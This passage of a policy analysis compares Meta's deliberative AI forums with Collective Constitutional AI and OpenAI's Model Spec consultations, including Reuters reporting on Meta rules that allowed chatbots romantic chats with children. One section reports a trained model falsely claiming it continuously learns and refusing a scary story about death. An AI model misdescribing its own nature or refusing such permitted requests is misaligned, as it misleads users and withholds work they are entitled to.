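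Meta's conduct conflicted most clearly with the forum's findings on romance. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters report, published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

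Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said Meta should never have allowed such conversations and that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company declined to give Reuters the revised document.

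The forum's participants were all adults, and none of the proposals was about children. But about three-quarters of participants in each country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, a proposal that made no exception for any age group. Meta's written rules still contradicted this result 16 months after it was published. Meta says that participants' concern for vulnerable users has informed its product strategy, but it had not removed these passages before a news agency asked about them.

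### Consultation without power

The main objection to the forums is that Meta gave participants no power over its decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection more precise by grading public participation according to how much authority an organization hands over. Two of the paper's co-authors worked at Meta's AI research laboratory.

| Level | Role of the public process |
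|---|---|
| 0 | None. The organization decides alone. |
| 1 | It informs the organization, which chooses when to consult, what to ask and how to interpret the answer. |
| 2 | It produces a decision specific enough to carry out. The organization does so by default, unless it amends or vetoes the decision under rules set in advance. |
| 3 | It produces a binding decision, as long as this is feasible. |
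| 4 | It produces binding decisions and starts automatically when an agreed condition arises. |
| 5 | It also governs when and how the organization uses such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's AI forums at Level 1. A company at that level can act on the advice it likes and ignore the rest. It can also credit the public with decisions it had already made, and outsiders will struggle to tell when it has done so. Meta's *Governance Innovation* goes too far in claiming that the forums "place more control in the hands of users", because participants controlled none of the company's decisions.

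Meta has shown that it can give up some control. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that makes binding rulings on individual posts and accounts. Ovadya and colleagues place these rulings at Level 4, while the board's broader policy advice is only at Level 1. The board does not represent the public, and Meta did not design it to. Meta's forums do use representative samples of the public, but the participants can only advise.

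But binding Meta to the 2023 results would have been a mistake. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organization can commit itself to a bad decision if the process behind it is weak, for example because participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. At the end of the weekend, many participants still misunderstood how chatbots work, and some proposals were too vague to carry out. An engineer implementing "as humanlike as possible" would have had to make most of the important choices alone. Level 2 would have been more realistic for a narrow question such as memory. Meta could have agreed beforehand to adopt any proposal that won a majority in all four countries, or to explain its refusal under published criteria.

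Supporters of the forums can reply that publishing the results is a form of accountability. Stanford, Meta's partner in the project, released detailed results for each country, including figures that undercut some of Meta's headlines, so journalists and campaigners can compare them with what the company does. Governments also often ignore the deliberations they commission, but Meta's critics cannot vote it out and have to rely on pressure from users, the press and regulators.

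Meta says in its defence that it designed the forum to give direction on basic values, which it can return to over many years and products. This approach is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly, but it also makes the company's claims harder to test, because a general preference for transparency is compatible with many product decisions.

In 2025, the organizers responded to some of this criticism in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, promising more disclosure of how Meta uses the results. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 about the findings and Meta's response, and Meta would support independent research on the data. Meta's 2026 account of the 2023 forum partly fulfils the promise of disclosure. It names areas that Meta says the forum influenced,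 which Broxmeyer had not done in 2024, but omits the dates and decisions needed to check those claims.

### The forums of 2024 and 2025

Towards the end of the 2023 forum, participants urged technology companies to keep holding such events, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. Meta held another in October 2024, consulting 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about how AI agents should personalize their help and interact with users.

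Participants again supported memory and favoured designs that gave users information and control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says they supported memory "as long as" transparency and user controls were in place, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab wrote "especially if", which would mean that some people supported memory even without those safeguards. Participants also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardized ones.

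The next forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people in India and the United States. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft also took part, so the questions no longer came from Meta alone. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology among the reviewers of the briefing materials, whereas Stanford's report on the 2023 forum did not name the members of its advisory committee.

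Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, as the 2023 participants had. They also wanted agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. Similarly, in 2023 people were more willing to let chatbots use personal data if the user had given permission.

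Participants in all three AI forums, across nine countries, have favored disclosure and user control. This preference is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the 2023 samples, although the same Stanford lab ran every forum with Meta's involvement. Only the United States and India have taken part twice, and the questions changed each time, so the results cannot show whether opinion in any country has shifted since 2023. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab said another industry-wide forum, with more companies, would follow in 2026.

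## How it compares with Collective Constitutional AI and other public-input projects

Meta describes using the forum's ratings to guide product decisions, not to train a model. In October 2023, the month of the forum, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project announced that they had trained a model on principles from the public, using a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project is a non-profit that works on public input into technology.

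Collective Constitutional AI builds on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a written list of principles, the constitution, replaces human judgments about which replies are harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages of training. In the first stage, a model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticizes its own answer using a principle drawn at random, and rewrites it. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each request, and an AI chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices are used to train a scoring system, and the model learns by trial and error to write replies that score well. People still judge which replies are helpful. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and wanted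 a larger set of stakeholders to redevelop them.

### From 1,002 Americans to 75 principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had attracted more spam. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But they screened people by asking whether they had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family, which is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT.

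Participants in Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Huang and colleagues told them that the rules they voted on would directly instruct a chatbot, a clearer statement of purpose than Meta gave its participants. People in pilots without examples had been confused, so the team supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

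The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. When it could, the team rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For instance, it turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users.

To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the score multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in each group:

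score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose all 708 people in group A agreed with a statement, but only half of the 386 in group B did. About 82% of people would support it, yet it would score only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would fail. The formula stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one. (The two groups add up to 1,094 people, more than the 1,002 in the sample, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

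Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution rather than on the votes. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, so that their training methods would be more likely to work. They then merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions for comparing replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles.

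Huang and colleagues think the seed statements made little difference, given how many others there were. However, at least nine of the 75 principles repeat or incorporate a seed statement, including those on torture, threatening language and universal equality. Participants might well have suggested these ideas anyway, but the public did not write the entire constitution.

### How the trained model behaved

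Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and its improvement on disability was comparatively large. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Raters judged the standard model more harmless by 22 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means preferring it about 53% of the time. This difference was barely statistically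 significant.

Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with Americans' answers. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. They suggest that it declined more often to give an opinion because participants had asked for impartiality. If so, a model can follow the public's wishes about how it should behave and still give answers that are less representative of the public's opinions.

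Other examples reflect less well on the public model. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", while the standard model said its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change. Huang and colleagues link this difference to a public principle favouring replies that indicate learning from mistakes. The public model's answer followed that principle but was misleading, even though the same constitution contains repeated instructions to be truthful. The public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, in line with a principle to choose the "least scary" response.

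Participants had voted on each statement separately, and the team left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues say such trade-offs need much more human input. They also gave every principle equal weight, although some surely mattered more to people than others, and had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution. The controlled comparison provides good evidence that the public constitution changed the model, but the evidence that the model did what participants meant is much weaker.

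### The two methods side by side

| | Meta's forum | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who was sampled | 1,545 people in four countries, plus 1,108 controls | 1,002 Americans already familiar with generative AI |
| Could people write proposals? | No | Yes, after voting on 30 statements |
| Did they learn and talk first? | Yes, with an information pack, small groups and experts | No, apart from brief instructions and answers to common questions |
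| How organizers handled disagreement | Published the ratings for every country | Dropped statements without enough support in both opinion groups |
| What came out | Ratings before and after deliberation | 75 principles |
| Was a model trained and tested? | Meta has not reported one | Yes, against a model with the standard constitution |

The projects handled disagreement differently partly because they had different purposes. The forum surveyed public opinion and could report a split, while Collective Constitutional AI had to produce instructions for a model. Its Polis participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, or individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement scored highly enough to be included, so the public constitution gives no guidance on the choice. A developer could at least see from the forum's published ratings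 that a question was contested.

### Turning a forum result into a principle

Some of the forum's results could easily have become principles in a constitution. For example, participants preferred chatbots that offer friendly companionship but not romance. Written as a Constitutional AI principle, this might read, "Choose the response that is warm and friendly but does not express or encourage romantic love."

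For example, a user who has had a bad day might tell the chatbot that they are falling in love with it. The chatbot could reply that it loves them too and has been waiting for them all day. Or it could thank them for confiding in it, explain that it is an AI and cannot be a partner, and ask what went wrong that day. The AI judge would pick the second reply. Training on thousands of similar choices would teach the chatbot to stay friendly without pretending to return a user's love.

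This principle is more precise than those in either constitution. The public one includes "Choose the response that is most friendly", which might even favour the declaration of love. Anthropic's standard constitution told the model to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user", which could also discourage the companionship that the forum's participants liked. A developer would still have to decide whether users could switch the rule off, since a large minority of participants would have allowed romance if users were informed.

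The forum's most popular proposal on memory, which let users see and delete their history, is a product rule that a company has to carry out in its software and data storage. It cannot become a principle of this kind because Constitutional AI works by comparing replies, and the wording of a reply cannot create a delete button or erase a stored record. A chatbot trained to tell users that they can delete their history would be saying something false unless engineers had built the feature. A principle could only improve how the chatbot talks about the feature, for example by favouring an accurate explanation of how to delete a record.

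Huang and colleagues ran into the same limit. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no means of reporting anything. They also excluded a statement that the AI should keep up with current events, because that requires more than changing the constitution. A method that trains only a chatbot's replies will never cover everything the public wants from it, though Meta's forum could ask about those other things too.

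### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI tried several approaches. In May 2023, it offered ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In a pilot the next month, the Collective Intelligence Project ranked the AI risks that most concerned Americans, using surveys to which participants could add their own ideas, according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

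One grant went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes its method, which starts with a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one for advice about abortion. Another chatbot interviews each participant about what the reply should take into account, and keeps asking until it can describe the value behind the participant's answer. Participants then read about people who moved from one value to another and judge whether those people became wiser. The judgments form a "moral graph", a map of which values participants consider wiser in a given situation.

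The researchers tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive requests. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share considered the final graph fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. The interviews prompt more reflection than voting on Polis does, and participants are not limited to proposals written by a company. But participants talk to a chatbot instead of each other, and the chatbot drafts the description of what they value.

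OpenAI later consulted people about its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced changes, some of which were informed by pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a further study of about 1,000 people, roughly a third of whom lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. Participants had to be able to read English.

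These participants judged examples instead of general principles. Each ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects open to reasonable disagreement, explained the rankings and wrote criteria for a good reply. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. If the figure refers to pairs of replies, random guessing would have matched 50% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which may have affected how it applied the Spec.

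An AI model and a researcher separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new version allowed political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions prohibited exploiting a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them.

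This mostly clarified an existing rule. OpenAI did not adopt two larger changes that many participants supported. It rejected more closely tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards. These reasons are defensible, since someone ranking four replies has little reason to think about millions of tailored political messages. OpenAI made the final decisions, as Meta did, but it published what it turned down and why, which Meta has not done for its 2023 forum.

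### What reached the companies' current rules

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, their model card said that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from Collective Constitutional AI, to Claude's constitution. That is only one principle out of 75, but it is easier to trace than anything Meta has credited to its forum.

The companies have since drawn less on such exercises in describing their rules. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new, long constitution that explains its reasoning. It said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, neither of which is a sample of the public. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it gave the reason that more capable models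 need good judgment where their instructions run out, which is an argument about the technology rather than a response to public consultation. OpenAI had, however, said in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, that it was still investing in collective alignment.

The public might have had views on some of the choices in the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI removed or cut back guidance about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and that it described this as retiring style guidance. The Americans in Anthropic's project had voted for principles about kindness and good manners.

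### Informed answers or open questions

A Deliberative Poll collects informed opinions on questions that participants don't choose. Polis lets participants raise the questions, but they vote quickly and on their own.

Defenders of Deliberative Polling can reply that measuring a change of mind requires fixed questions, and that a balanced committee can choose them, though Meta helped choose the questions for its own forum. They can also argue that open participation has little value if it collects phantom opinions. Huang and colleagues concede part of this, writing that deliberation "could also yield a more reflective public voice".

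Huang and colleagues defend Polis by arguing that a fair process gives every participant an equal chance to express views and vote. They also found little polarization. On their measure, the median statement was about as divisive as one with 87.5% of voters in favour and 12.5% against. But many of the statements were as general as "The AI should be kind", and they acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. The forum's narrower questions about romance and offensive answers divided people much more.

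The forum's results give some support to the Polis approach, because most ratings did not change significantly after deliberation. On those questions, a quick vote might have given a developer much the same answer for far less money and effort. Memory was an exception, but nobody could have known that before running the forum.

An organizer could combine the methods by collecting statements on Polis and then holding a Deliberative Poll on the ones that divide people. Participants would set much of the agenda, and the expensive weekend would be spent on questions that Anthropic's project had to leave out, such as whether to put individual liberty or the common good first. The organizer would still decide which statements to remove and how to word the rest.
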